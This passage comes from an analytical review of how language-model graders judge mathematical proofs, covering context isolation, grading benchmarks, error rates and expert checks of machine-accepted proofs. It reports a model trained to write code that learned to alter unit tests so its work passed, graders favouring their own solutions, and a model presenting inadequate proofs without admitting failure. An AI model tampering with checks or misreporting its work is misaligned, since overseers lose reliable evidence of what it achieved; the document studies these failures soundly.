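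The low score could reflect wrong acceptances, stalled attempts or both. On PB-Adv-017, the reduced version's internal grader gave 6 out of 7 to a completely incorrect solution, and later rounds did not improve it. The pipeline accepts only perfect scores, so it correctly rejected the proof, but the high score may have kept the solver working on a hopeless approach.

A grader's strictness also depends on which model wrote the solution. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs by 17 models passed the ordinary HumanEval tests. The rate rose with the models' ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, who found that weaker models produce more false positives, but Stroebl and colleagues measured a different rate, the share of passing programs that are wrong. That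 share is higher for weaker models because they write fewer correct programs.

When a grader that gives numerical scores passes wrong answers from one solver more often than from another, adjusting the pass mark for each solver can remove the difference. Iyengar examined 19 reward models, models trained to score answers. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of them passed wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion version. Iyengar then set the mark separately for each solver so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 then passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce. Adjusting the mark worked because the scores of all the larger model's answers had shifted upward together. It would not separate a correct proof from a wrong one if both received the same high score. A developer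 who replaces the solver should therefore measure the grader again.

The clearest case of a better grader removing a fault comes from training. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes experiments in which OpenAI trained o3-mini models to write code. When the grader checked only whether the unit tests passed, the model learned to alter the tests and tried to do so in nearly 80% of cases. A model trained with a stronger grader that penalised this tampering did not cheat. That grader fixed one known form of cheating, and *The Policy Cliff* warns that such repairs can also push a model abruptly into more sophisticated failures, which the improved grader may miss.

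## Whether a fresh context makes the check more accurate

Strict, repeated grading does little to catch errors that a grader almost never detects. Dang and colleagues think the grader would detect more of them if its context left out the rest of the proof, so their pipeline settles doubtful lemmas in a fresh context. If they are right, a grader should accept a flawed argument more often inside a plausible proof than on its own.

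The grader in a loop already works in a separate call and normally sees only the problem and the current draft, so anything that misleads it would have to be in the draft. The text for PB-Adv-011 shows that a draft's wording can change the verdict, since the grader never passed a version that lacked the solver's admission and summary. But the grader could see from those lines how little the solver was claiming, which is different from being misled by a plausible proof that hides a false step.

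### Seventy-three lemmas with and without their context

Dang and colleagues tested their explanation on the 73 lemmas that their pipeline extracted from the 30 problems of IMO-ProofBench Advanced in one run with Gemini 3 Flash. The same solver and grader tried to prove each lemma or its negation, first in isolation and then with added context: the original problem, two earlier drafts and a note explaining where the lemma came from.

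The pipeline settled 30 lemmas in isolation and 25 with the context of the earlier attempt. It failed to settle 20 of the original 30 once that context was added. Dang and colleagues conclude that seeing the earlier attempt materially harms the model's ability to settle a claim.

Their figures imply the rest of this table:

| | Settled with context | Not settled with context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
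| Settled in isolation | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Not settled in isolation | 15 | 28 | 43 |
| Total | 25 | 48 | 73 |

The pipeline settled 15 lemmas only when it had the context and 20 only when it did not. If context made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. A 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding context runs from a loss of about 23 percentage points to a gain of about 9.

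The 20 failures are less serious than they sound, because a solver that proves a lemma once may fail on a second attempt under the same conditions. With context, the pipeline settled 33% of the lemmas it had settled in isolation and 35% of those it had not. It should tend to settle easy lemmas both times and hard ones neither time, but success in isolation did not predict success with context. Either chance determined most outcomes, or the context helped with some lemmas and hurt with others.

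A second set of isolated attempts would help separate these explanations, and Dang and colleagues seem to have one. They had the original run's outcomes, and they write that they then reran the lemmas under both conditions. But they do not say which isolated attempts produced the figure of 30, or how often the two sets agreed. If about 20 of the 30 also failed in a second isolated attempt, those failures would not be evidence against context.

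The definition of success is a further difficulty. The pipeline counted as settling a lemma if its own grader gave a proof of the lemma or its negation at least 5 out of 7. Dang and colleagues elsewhere require a 6 for a correct solution, and the pass mark in their published algorithm is 7. They do not report checking whether the verdicts were true, so a wrong proof that the grader passed counted as a success. If the context had made the grader careful enough to reject five wrong proofs it had previously accepted, the total would also have fallen from 30 to 25.

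The direction of the result also fits the theory poorly. A misleading context should make the grader accept too many proofs, but fewer passed when the context was present. This looks more like a solver distracted by failed drafts, which would help explain a Cognitive Plateau rather than a Cognitive Well. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it measures the solver's success and the grader's verdict together. Dang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test unrelated text of the same length, so longer prompts alone might have caused any harm.

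Another of their tests measured wrong acceptances directly. Their strict grader twice marked 1,000 solutions that human experts had already marked, once without extra material and once with three of the pipeline's own attempts at the same problem. The attempts raised the share of incorrect solutions it accepted from 17% to 27%, as the theory predicts, but also reduced the share of correct solutions it rejected from 26% to 9%. The gap between its acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions grew from 57 to 64 percentage points, so the extra context made the grader more lenient but no worse at telling the two apart.

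### Removing the lemma stage altogether

Removing the lemma stage had a much clearer effect, lowering the score with Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 34.3%. The reduced pipeline had a generous token budget, so a lack of computation does not explain the drop.

Chance probably does not explain the 21-point gap either. Dang and colleagues ran their full pipeline ten times with Gemini 3 Flash, and the spread of results implies that a single run typically lands within about 5 percentage points of the average. If Gemini 2.5 Pro varies similarly, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points, a third of the observed gap.

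The runs on PB-Adv-017 suggest how the lemmas might help. Dang and colleagues took solutions from five points in each run and graded them with ProofAutoGrader. Neither version made progress in the first 60% of the run. The full pipeline then accumulated proved lemmas and reached 7 out of 7, while the reduced version never improved on its incorrect solution.

This comparison is limited evidence because Dang and colleagues chose problems that the full pipeline had already solved with at least one proved lemma. They report a large drop, with the reduced version scoring below 7 on six of these problems and getting 0 each time. But a second run of the full pipeline might also have failed on some of them. The scores over all 30 problems are better evidence because they avoid this selection.

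Even those scores cannot show that isolation caused the improvement, because removing the whole lemma stage removes more than the fresh context. In that stage, the model also states exactly what is missing, turns the gap into a smaller problem, attempts a disproof, and gives later solvers a result to build on. A pipeline could do all of this with the old drafts still in view.

The 73-lemma experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a fresh context, and the difference there was only five lemmas. Much of the 21-point improvement may therefore come from stating and testing the gap. This inference is tentative because the two experiments used different models and measured different outcomes. More rounds of lemma extraction did not clearly help. With Gemini 3 Flash, one round gave 52.4%, three gave 58.1% and six gave 47.6%, but these differences are small enough to be noise.

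### Reviewing a text in a new session

Experiments outside mathematics have compared reviewing a text in the session that produced it with reviewing it in a new session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed each piece, either in the original session or in a new session that contained only that piece.

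Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines two measures. Precision, P, is the share of reported faults that match planted errors, and recall, R, is the share of planted errors that the review finds. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The first version of *Cross-Context Review* reported that the fresh session scored 4.0 points higher than the same session. Song's *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites this gain as established, but the updated *Cross-Context Review* no longer supports it. Song rechecked the records and found that 92% of the fault descriptions from one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The descriptions might not have been genuine model output, so Song excluded the run. The fresh session now leads by 28.6% to 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). It led by 37.2% to 25.7% in the first run but trailed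 by 25.0% to 28.6% in the second.

The fresh session found slightly fewer of the planted errors, 27.1% compared with 28.3%. It scored slightly higher on F1 because it reported fewer faults that matched no planted error. A loop avoids accepting wrong solutions only if the grader finds the errors, so these figures give little reason to expect a fresh context to help.

A fresh review clearly outperformed a second review in the same session, which scored 21.7% with the first review still visible. But the reviews also differed in language, with Korean used in the same session and English in the fresh one, and the fresh reviewer did not see the original request. When Song gave a fresh session both the request and the text, the review scored 23.8%, lower than a single review in the original session. This condition is the closest to a solver-grader loop, because a grader has to see the problem to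 know whether the proof answers it.

In a related pilot in *Cross-Context Verification*, a second reviewer saw the first reviewer's findings and reasoning. It confirmed all 15 findings, although the reported F1 of 0.329 implies that only about five matched planted errors. The second reviewer seems to have deferred to the first. However, some of the unmatched findings may have been real faults, and the pilot covered only three texts and did not test a reviewer who saw the findings without the reasoning.

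Replacing one of two fresh Claude reviews with a GPT-5.4 review raised the share of planted errors the pair caught from 42.7% to 56.7% on the same 30 texts (Song, 2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*). The mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the stronger reviewer.

### Errors in a model's own text

A fresh context might also help because a model treats its own words differently from someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The model then continued, and Tsui recorded whether it reached the correct result. The blind spot is

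1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in a user's message would correct about 28% of the same errors in its own answer. Missing knowledge cannot explain this gap, because the models can correct the same errors in a user's message.

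This is a good reason to separate solver and grader, but loops already do this and give the grader the solver's text as input. The blind spot was also small or reversed in reasoning models, which most current proof systems use. In the other models, adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% without removing anything from the context.

The result for natural errors matters more for loops. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A strict grader might catch more, since the user's message in Tsui's printed example does not ask the model to check anything. But the low figures suggest that a model still misses many of its real errors even when it no longer treats the text as its own.

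Lemmata's *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader*, a blog post about an informal experiment, reports mixed results in mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 12 olympiad problems with instructions to admit failure, but presented six inadequate proofs without doing so. In fresh sessions, the same model judged that four of the six had significant gaps, and it passed all three correct proofs. OpenAI's o3-mini-high caught only one of its own six inadequate proofs in the same test. Gemini's improvement can't be attributed entirely to the fresh session, because the task had also changed to deciding whether a given proof was largely complete.

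Gemini flagged the gap in one of the two proofs it still passed, but called it not critical. Dang and colleagues describe this kind of mistake, and Lemmata suggests that the correct final answer may have made the model lenient. A new session could not prevent this mistake because the grader still had the whole solution, including the final answer.

In another case, Gemini's claimed proof of an open conjecture cited a theorem that Gemini had probably invented. Lemmata gave Gemini only the supposed theorem in a fresh session, much as conjecture extraction would. Gemini labelled it correct, but labelled it incorrect when web search was switched on.

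### Checking each step with the whole proof in view

A grader can also examine steps separately without losing access to the rest of the proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* describes an agent that makes three lists for each step: the premises taken from the proof, any substantial outside facts, and routine background. Every outside fact needs its own proof or a precise source. The agent accepts the proof only if it can verify every step, and it marks a step as flawed only if it can name a false statement or an invalid inference.

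The test used 21 proofs of research questions from FirstProof. Experts had found 11 of them valid and 10 invalid. For an invalid proof, a grader had to identify a faulty step as well as reject the proof. The table gives averages over three runs; Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, here running the same base model in all three rows:

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 |
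|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary grading | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex, strict grading of the whole proof | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Codex, one sentence at a time | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Codex, step by step with tracked premises | 8.0 | 10.0 |

The full method rejected all ten invalid proofs, while ordinary grading rejected about eight. Reading one sentence at a time, without tracking the premises, achieved most of this improvement. It also classified 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same number as the full method, because tracking the premises led the grader to reject one more invalid proof and one more valid one.

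All three simpler methods accepted a flawed proof by Aletheia for FirstProof's Question 7. The proof relied on a false generalization of a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space. For a suitable finite space, a covering that places k points over each original point multiplies this number by k. Aletheia used a version of this rule for certain infinite spaces and derived a contradiction from it. The argument looks rigorous when read in order, because each conclusion follows once the reader accepts the generalized rule. The agent had to list that rule as an outside fact and find support for it.

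The agent caught this error with the surrounding proof still available, so a fresh context is not the only way to expose a false claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro did even better with a simpler method, a single prompt asking it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, and reached the correct verdict on all 21 proofs. According to the paper, Gemini may have trained on public FirstProof material, so this result is weak evidence that the prompt works. The same concern applies to the other results, although the agent's runs were repeated whenever their logs showed direct exposure to that material.

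### Conventions that an isolated lemma can lose

The three valid proofs that the agent failed to verify illustrate the opposite danger. One was another Aletheia proof for Question 7, which concerns a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group, a type of continuous symmetry group. Specialists assume the subgroup is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it faithfully. The proof relies on this assumption without stating it. Without knowledge of the convention, the agent did not add the assumption. It verified the proof after receiving a reference solution and the original problem conditions.

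That extra context supplied a missing hypothesis, though a reference solution can also show the agent what a correct argument looks like. Extraction, by contrast, can remove hypotheses, because a solver working on an isolated lemma sees only those the extractor included. If the extractor leaves out linearity, the lemma may become impossible to prove, or even false.

The other two proofs, both for Question 10, divide by the diagonal entries of a positive semidefinite matrix, a symmetric matrix A for which xᵀAx is never negative. These entries can be zero, but experts assume that they are positive for the matrices in this problem. If an extractor wrote the lemma "every diagonal entry of a positive semidefinite matrix is positive", the 2 × 2 matrix with 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere would disprove it. Later solvers might then abandon a valid argument, as with the misworded lemma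 from PB-Adv-019.

Telling the extractor to include every definition helps only if it recognises the convention. The risk that it misses one is probably greater in research mathematics than on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, because olympiad problems are usually written to be self-contained.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would keep the argument fixed and change only the text around it. Experts would first collect wrong proofs, locate the faulty step in each, and list every hypothesis the step needs. They would do the same for sound steps from correct proofs. The experiment would not use a solver, so distraction in the solver could not affect the result.

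The same grader would then judge each step, with its hypotheses, in three settings: in its original proof, on its own, and alongside unrelated but sound mathematics of the same length. If a plausible proof misleads the grader, it should accept faulty steps most often in the original setting. If long prompts are the problem, it should do about as badly with the unrelated text. Judging the sound steps in the same way would show whether isolation improves accuracy or merely makes the grader reject more.

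Each grading would need many repetitions to separate the effect of context from ordinary variation. The sample would also need to be much larger than 73. If adding context really lowers the success rate by 7 percentage points, and outcomes vary as much as they did for Dang and colleagues, an experiment with one attempt per lemma in each condition would need about 800 lemmas to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Several attempts per lemma would reduce that number.

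A second experiment could measure what isolation contributes to the finished pipeline. One version would run unchanged, and the other would also show the old drafts to the solvers and graders that handle the lemmas. Both would extract lemmas, test their negations and have the same budget. Experts would then mark every solution that either version accepted, without knowing which version had produced it.

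## What a grader's benchmark score says about the proofs it accepts

A grader with a high score on IMO-GradingBench may accept more wrong proofs than a grader with a low one. This benchmark, which Luong and colleagues released with IMO-ProofBench, is the usual test of how closely graders agree with human experts on olympiad proofs. Comparing graders on this agreement is the obvious way to choose one for a solver-grader loop.

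### How IMO-GradingBench scores a grader

The benchmark consists of 1,000 model-written solutions to the 30 problems of IMO-ProofBench Advanced, each with a human mark from 0 to 7. The grader receives only the problem and the solution, as it would in a loop.

Luong and colleagues use two measures. For accuracy, they sort the marks into four categories: correct (7), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). Accuracy is the share of solutions that the grader puts in the same category as the expert. The other measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the grader's mark g and the expert's mark h as a share of the seven available points:

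(1/n) · Σ |g − h| / 7.

The category a grader chooses counts as a mark of 7, 6, 1 or 0, so even a grader that always chose the right category would have an error of 3.9%.

Of the models tested in 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 54.0%. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal level at that year's IMO had the lowest error, 18.4%, or about 1.3 points per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 44.3% accuracy and an error of 30.2%. The four categories are roughly equal in size, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

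Accuracy and mean absolute error suit an examiner better than a solver-grader loop. Accuracy counts a mark of 1 for a proof worth 0 as just as wrong as a mark of 7, although the loop would reject the proof at 1 and accept it at 7. Mean absolute error doesn't distinguish marks that are too high from marks that are too low. A grader that gives 1 to a perfect proof and one that gives 7 to a proof worth 1 are both off by six points, but only the second accepts a wrong proof.

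A grader's verdict can even count as accurate when it wrongly accepts a solution. Suppose an expert gives a solution a mark of 4 and the grader gives it 6. Both marks are in the "almost correct" category, so the verdict counts as accurate, but it is a false positive under the cutoff of 6 that Dang and colleagues use.

### A low score for a strict grader

The 1,000 solutions on which Dang and colleagues tested their strict grader, with and without three of the pipeline's own attempts as extra material, were those of IMO-GradingBench. The full results, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro, include ProofAutoGrader, which has a reference solution:

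| Grader | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grader | 28.1% | 25.9% | 17.2% | 26.1% |
| Strict grader with three attempts | 49.8% | 19.9% | 26.9% | 8.8% |
| ProofAutoGrader | 59.4% | 17.6% | 31.7% | 6.2% |

The strict grader's accuracy is barely better than guessing, but it accepts the smallest share of incorrect solutions, little more than half the share that ProofAutoGrader accepts.

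Much of the grader's low accuracy comes from disagreements that make no difference to a loop. On about a quarter of the solutions, the grader and the expert disagreed only about whether a failed attempt deserved a few points or none. Merging these two lowest categories raises the grader's accuracy from 28.1% to 53.7%.

The error rates can also be used to estimate how often each grader is right to accept or reject a solution. Given the sizes of the categories, between a quarter and a half of the benchmark's solutions should have an expert mark of 6 or 7. Over that range, the strict grader is right about 78% to 81% of the time and ProofAutoGrader about 75% to 81%. Although one grader has twice the benchmark accuracy of the other, they are about equally good at deciding whether to accept a solution, which is the decision that matters to a loop.

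ProofAutoGrader has a high false positive rate, which is surprising because it can look up the solution. Dang and colleagues explain that it was designed to match human marks, which rarely fall between 2 and 5. Its prompt offers only the marks 0, 1, 6 and 7, so it must mark a solution worth 4 or 5 either far too low or slightly too high. Some of its false positives may therefore be solutions that an expert found fairly good, but the published rates do not show how many.

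Dang and colleagues report that the plain strict grader works better in their pipeline than the variant with three attempts, although the variant does better on the benchmark. They attribute this to the variant's higher false positive rate. They do not report the two pipelines' scores together, so the size of the difference is unclear. They also expect that ProofAutoGrader would do harm if it were used to decide when a pipeline stops, but this is untested because ProofAutoGrader needs a reference solution and a loop has none.

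### What each kind of error costs

Wrongly rejecting a proof adds another round to the search, while wrongly accepting one ends it. In Dang and colleagues' pipeline, a correct proof that the grader rejects may still reach the user as the best attempt. Many solutions that their grader rated as imperfect received higher marks from ProofAutoGrader.

To compare what the graders' acceptances are worth, take 100 candidate solutions of which 20 are correct. The strict grader accepts about 15 of the correct ones and 14 of the 80 incorrect ones, so 48% of its acceptances are wrong. ProofAutoGrader accepts about 19 of the correct ones and 25 of the incorrect ones, and 57% of its acceptances are wrong. The same calculation for other shares of correct candidates gives:

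| Correct candidates | Wrong acceptances, strict grader | Wrong acceptances, strict grader with three attempts | Wrong acceptances, ProofAutoGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| 20% | 48% | 54% | 57% |
| 50% | 19% | 23% | 25% |

The strict grader is better in every row, but results differ much more between rows than between graders, so how hard the problems are for the solver matters more than which of these graders checks the result.

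If a grader has false positive rate a and false negative rate b, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by (1 − b)/a, which is 4.3 for the strict grader and 3.0 for ProofAutoGrader. A rejection divides the odds by (1 − a)/b, which is 3.2 for the strict grader and 11 for ProofAutoGrader. ProofAutoGrader's rejections are therefore much stronger evidence than the strict grader's, which is valuable in an examiner. But a loop ends with an acceptance, so the strict grader has the advantage there because its acceptances are stronger evidence.

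At these rates, a strict grader slows the loop moderately. If each round produced a new candidate with a 20% chance of being correct, instead of a revision, the loop would accept something after 3.5 rounds on average with the strict grader and 2.3 with ProofAutoGrader. An over-strict grader may also do some damage, for instance by leading the solver to rewrite a sound step. And if a pipeline reports failure when its budget runs out, instead of returning its best attempt, it can lose a correct proof that the grader rejected.

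The complete pipeline accepts a solution only after three perfect scores, rather than a single mark of 6, so none of these percentages is its error rate. If three gradings at the rates above were independent and 20% of candidates were correct, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong would fall from 48% to about 5%, but only 40% of correct proofs would pass. If the grader instead repeated its first verdict every time, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong would stay at 48%.

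### Where graders go wrong on individual proofs

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) examined the mistakes in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Five experts marked 435 solutions that three models wrote to 145 competition problems. The team built ProofGrader, which gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme and takes the median of five gradings. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average.

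They also read 50 solutions on which two of the five gradings had missed the expert's mark by at least two points. Marks were too high about as often as they were too low. When ProofGrader marked too high, it often treated a fatal error, such as an invalid reduction to a simpler case, as a small gap in the justification. It also gave credit for sophisticated techniques, and for following the structure of the marking scheme, when the central claim was false. When it marked too low, it had typically penalised a false start in a proof that was correct in the end, counted one flaw twice or required reasons for trivial steps.

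This fits Dang and colleagues' account of a Cognitive Well. It also goes further, since ProofGrader made the mistake even though it had been given a correct solution, so having a correct solution is evidently not enough for a grader to recognise that another proof has failed.

Without a reference solution or a marking scheme, as in a loop, o3 marked the weakest proofs (worth 0 to 2 points) an average of 1.7 points too high. It gave the best proofs about 0.8 points less than with both aids. Its marks moved towards the middle, as one would expect from a grader that cannot tell how close a proof is to complete. An average error of 1.7 points would not raise a worthless proof past a pass mark of 6, so wrong acceptances come from proofs that o3 overrates by far more than that.

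The marking scheme helped much more than the reference solution. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked solutions 1.5 points too high with neither, 1.3 points too high with a reference solution alone, and 0.15 points too high with a marking scheme alone. A marking scheme sets out how much each step is worth, and Dang and colleagues think a grader cannot work this out for a problem it cannot solve.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether graders favour their own solutions, with less clear results. Even with both aids, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own solutions 1.42 points too high and o3's about right, a difference of 1.5 points in its generosity to the two. The o3 grader marked its own solutions slightly too low. But o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were also more generous to Gemini's solutions than to o3's, by about 0.7 points each. Roughly half of Gemini's apparent bias towards itself therefore seems to come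 from something in its proofs that also leads other models to mark them too generously. Using a different model as the grader would probably remove some of this generosity but not all of it.

Detailed marks help a grader choose among drafts. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and asked several graders to pick the best one. Human experts gave ProofGrader's choices an average of 4.14 points, and always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. The choices of a grader that answered only "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, because it could not rank proofs that received the same answer. But even ProofGrader's choices averaged well below a passing mark. A grader can be very good at finding the best of 16 proofs and still be unable to tell whether that proof is good enough to stop the search.

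### Newer models and repeated gradings

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 48 flawed solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. People had made these by adding errors to correct solutions, choosing errors that should lose a certain number of marks. The most common were logical gaps and misapplied theorems. An error in a fundamental step usually lost marks in later parts of the proof as well, so a grader that marked each part separately without noticing the error would give the solution too high a mark.

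Their main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49.

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of solutions that the expert marked i and the model marked j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Two human experts had an agreement score of 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70, which some educational testers treat as the minimum for automated marking. Without these aids, the best model scored 0.53. The sample is small, and the experts gave identical marks to only 58% of the solutions, so the gap between the experts and the best aided models is uncertain. The drop to 0.53 matters more for loops, because the grader in a loop never has these aids.

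Asking a model many times did little to correct its bias, the average amount by which it marks too high or too low. The next table compares one grading with the most common mark in 16 gradings, and with a method called MABGrader. All three had the reference solution and marking scheme:

| Model | Bias, one grading | Bias, vote of 16 | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
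| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.35 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.73 | +1.81 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.24 | +2.15 | +0.20 |

A model that marks a proof too high once will usually do so again. This is partly because the 16 gradings were run at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little randomness in the model's output. But Dang and colleagues use the same temperature when Gemini 2.5 Pro is their grader, so their three gradings may be much closer to one repeated verdict than to three independent ones.

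MABGrader changes what the model has to do. For each possible mark from 0 to 7, the model writes a defence of that mark, and the same model then judges how fair each defence is. The method treats the eight marks like slot machines with unknown payouts. After trying each once, it always picks the mark g with the largest value of

μ_g + c·√(2 ln t / N_g),

where μ_g is the average fairness rating so far, N_g is the number of times it has tried that mark, t is the round and c is a constant. The second term favours marks that it has tried less often. With Gemini 3 Pro, this raised agreement with the experts from 0.45 for a vote of 16 to 0.63. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reached 0.66, the highest value in that comparison, but an ordinary vote with ProofGrader's prompt did equally well. MABGrader also needs a reference solution, so it cannot serve as the grader in a loop.

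One result conflicts with those of Ma and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the solutions more than a point too high when it had the reference solution and marking scheme, and about half a point too low when it had neither. This may be because Ospanov and colleagues made their flawed solutions by altering copies of a correct one, so a grader that compares them with the reference will find a close match nearly everywhere. The reference and marking scheme may therefore make a grader more lenient with these near-copies, even though they make it stricter with a model's own failed attempts.

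The newest models in this study date from spring 2026, and later ones may grade better. The planted errors also differ from those solvers make. Still, the results show no sign that stronger solvers had become reliable graders of single proofs by then.

### Graders that may decline to judge

A checker can certify some answers and give no verdict on the rest. Theoria, from July 2026, works this way. It certified answers to 105 of 185 problems, and 96 of those were right under strict matching. The error rate among certified answers was about 9%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

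Whether this is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If the user gains 1 from a correct answer and loses L from a wrong one, relying on the certified answers is worthwhile as long as 9L is less than 96, or L is below about 11. The limit is much lower for the strict grader of Dang and colleagues. It is 4.3 when half of the candidates are correct and about 1.1 when 20% are.

The user also needs to know what the checking adds. Suppose that the system had an answer for each of the 80 problems on which it declined, and that r of those answers were right. Declining then forgoes r correct answers and avoids 80 − r wrong ones. If checking costs c per problem, it repays its cost when

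(80 − r)·L > r + 185c.

If c = 0.1 and half of the 80 declined answers were right, checking is worthwhile once a mistake does about 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If 70 of them were right instead, a mistake would have to do nearly nine times as much harm. A high success rate among certified answers therefore doesn't by itself justify a checker, since a checker that declined answers at random would leave the success rate unchanged and only reduce the number of answers.

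### When a model also marks the final result

Most published scores for pipelines also come from a model grader. Dang and colleagues used ProofAutoGrader for most of their results, including their evidence that strict grading alone is not enough. ProofAutoGrader runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the pipeline does too, the same model writes the proof, accepts or rejects it, and then grades it for the benchmark, this time with a reference solution.

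People usually defend this practice by citing ProofAutoGrader's correlation of 0.93 with the experts' averages across 14 systems. Luong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 across 170 of Google DeepMind's internal systems. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it would be perfect even if the grader gave every system 15 percentage points too many.

The 14 systems' expert scores ranged from 2.9% to 65.7%, and such a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to achieve. At that spread, a correlation of 0.93 still leaves a typical error of six or seven percentage points after the best possible linear correction. The highest-scoring system, the gold-medal version of Gemini Deep Think, accounts for about 60% of the variance in the expert scores. Dang and colleagues note that ProofAutoGrader's score for that system differed from the experts' score by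 15 percentage points, which is equivalent to four and a half complete solutions on a 30-problem benchmark.

Judging by the error rates from IMO-GradingBench, gaps of this size should not be rare. Suppose that 15 of a system's 30 solutions are incorrect. At a false positive rate of 31.7%, ProofAutoGrader would give about five of them at least 6 points each, which could raise the system's score by up to 14 percentage points. Correct solutions that it wrongly rejects would offset only a small part of this increase.

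Such errors matter less when they affect both sides of a comparison equally. The 21-point difference between the full pipeline of Dang and colleagues and the version without lemmas would remain if ProofAutoGrader inflated both scores equally. But the two versions may produce different kinds of wrong proof, and the version whose errors are harder to detect would have its score inflated more. Of the two scores, only the full pipeline's has support from expert marks.

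## How machine-accepted proofs fare when experts check them

Open research questions lack the reference solutions and marking schemes that olympiad problems have, so usually only an expert who reads the proof can tell whether a grader was right to accept it. Wrong acceptances also do more harm in research, because they take up the time of the few people who can read the proof, and others may build on the result before anyone notices the error.

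### Aletheia and the open Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site still listed as open. As Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report, Aletheia's own grader passed answers to 212 of them. Mathematicians then went through these answers and reached a clear verdict on 200:

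| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of these acceptances were wrong, judged on correctness alone. The grader need not have been especially bad to produce this result. If Aletheia had no correct answer to any of the 488 problems on which its grader passed nothing, then it failed to solve 625 problems in total, and the loop accepted a wrong answer on 137 of them, or 22%. Even at that rate, wrong acceptances outnumbered the 63 correct answers by more than two to one. The false positive rate for a single draft could be much lower, since a loop may grade many drafts of each answer. The count of flawed answers is slightly uncertain because most of the first readers were not specialists and they worked quickly.

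The 50 answers in the middle row were logically valid but did not solve the intended problem. Aletheia had not seen the definitions on Bloom's site, so it often chose a legitimate but unintended meaning of a technical term, which often made the problem trivial. In other cases the published problem was faulty. Aletheia correctly solved Problem 75 as stated on the site, which had accurately copied it from a paper in which Erdős misstated his own question. Neither a comparison with the stated problem nor a proof assistant would have revealed the mistake, as with the degenerate function that QED first produced.

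Joseph Myers wrote in a thread on the Lean Zulip (2026), a forum for Lean users, that systems that formalise their own work could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but would be much less help in judging whether a correct result was interesting. Feng and colleagues write that Lean covers only a tiny part of the research literature, which limits what a system can prove with it.

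Nine of the 13 useful answers were already in the literature. Four seemed to be new, though none would amount to a research paper. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports eight known and five new, probably from an earlier version, since the number of new results fell as outside experts found older solutions. Searching for older solutions took longer than checking the proofs.

Experts did not always agree about correctness either. Four of the five mathematicians who read Aletheia's original answer to Problem 1051 accepted it, and the fifth marked it incorrect. Even after discussion, they disagreed about a step justified by appeal to "standard comparison theorems". People who grade proofs written in ordinary language also have to decide which gaps are harmless.

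### The first batch of First Proof

Readers of the Erdős answers had no agreed solutions to compare them with, but the ten research questions in *First Proof* (2026) had solutions. The organisers released the questions on 5 February 2026 and held back the solutions until 13 February.

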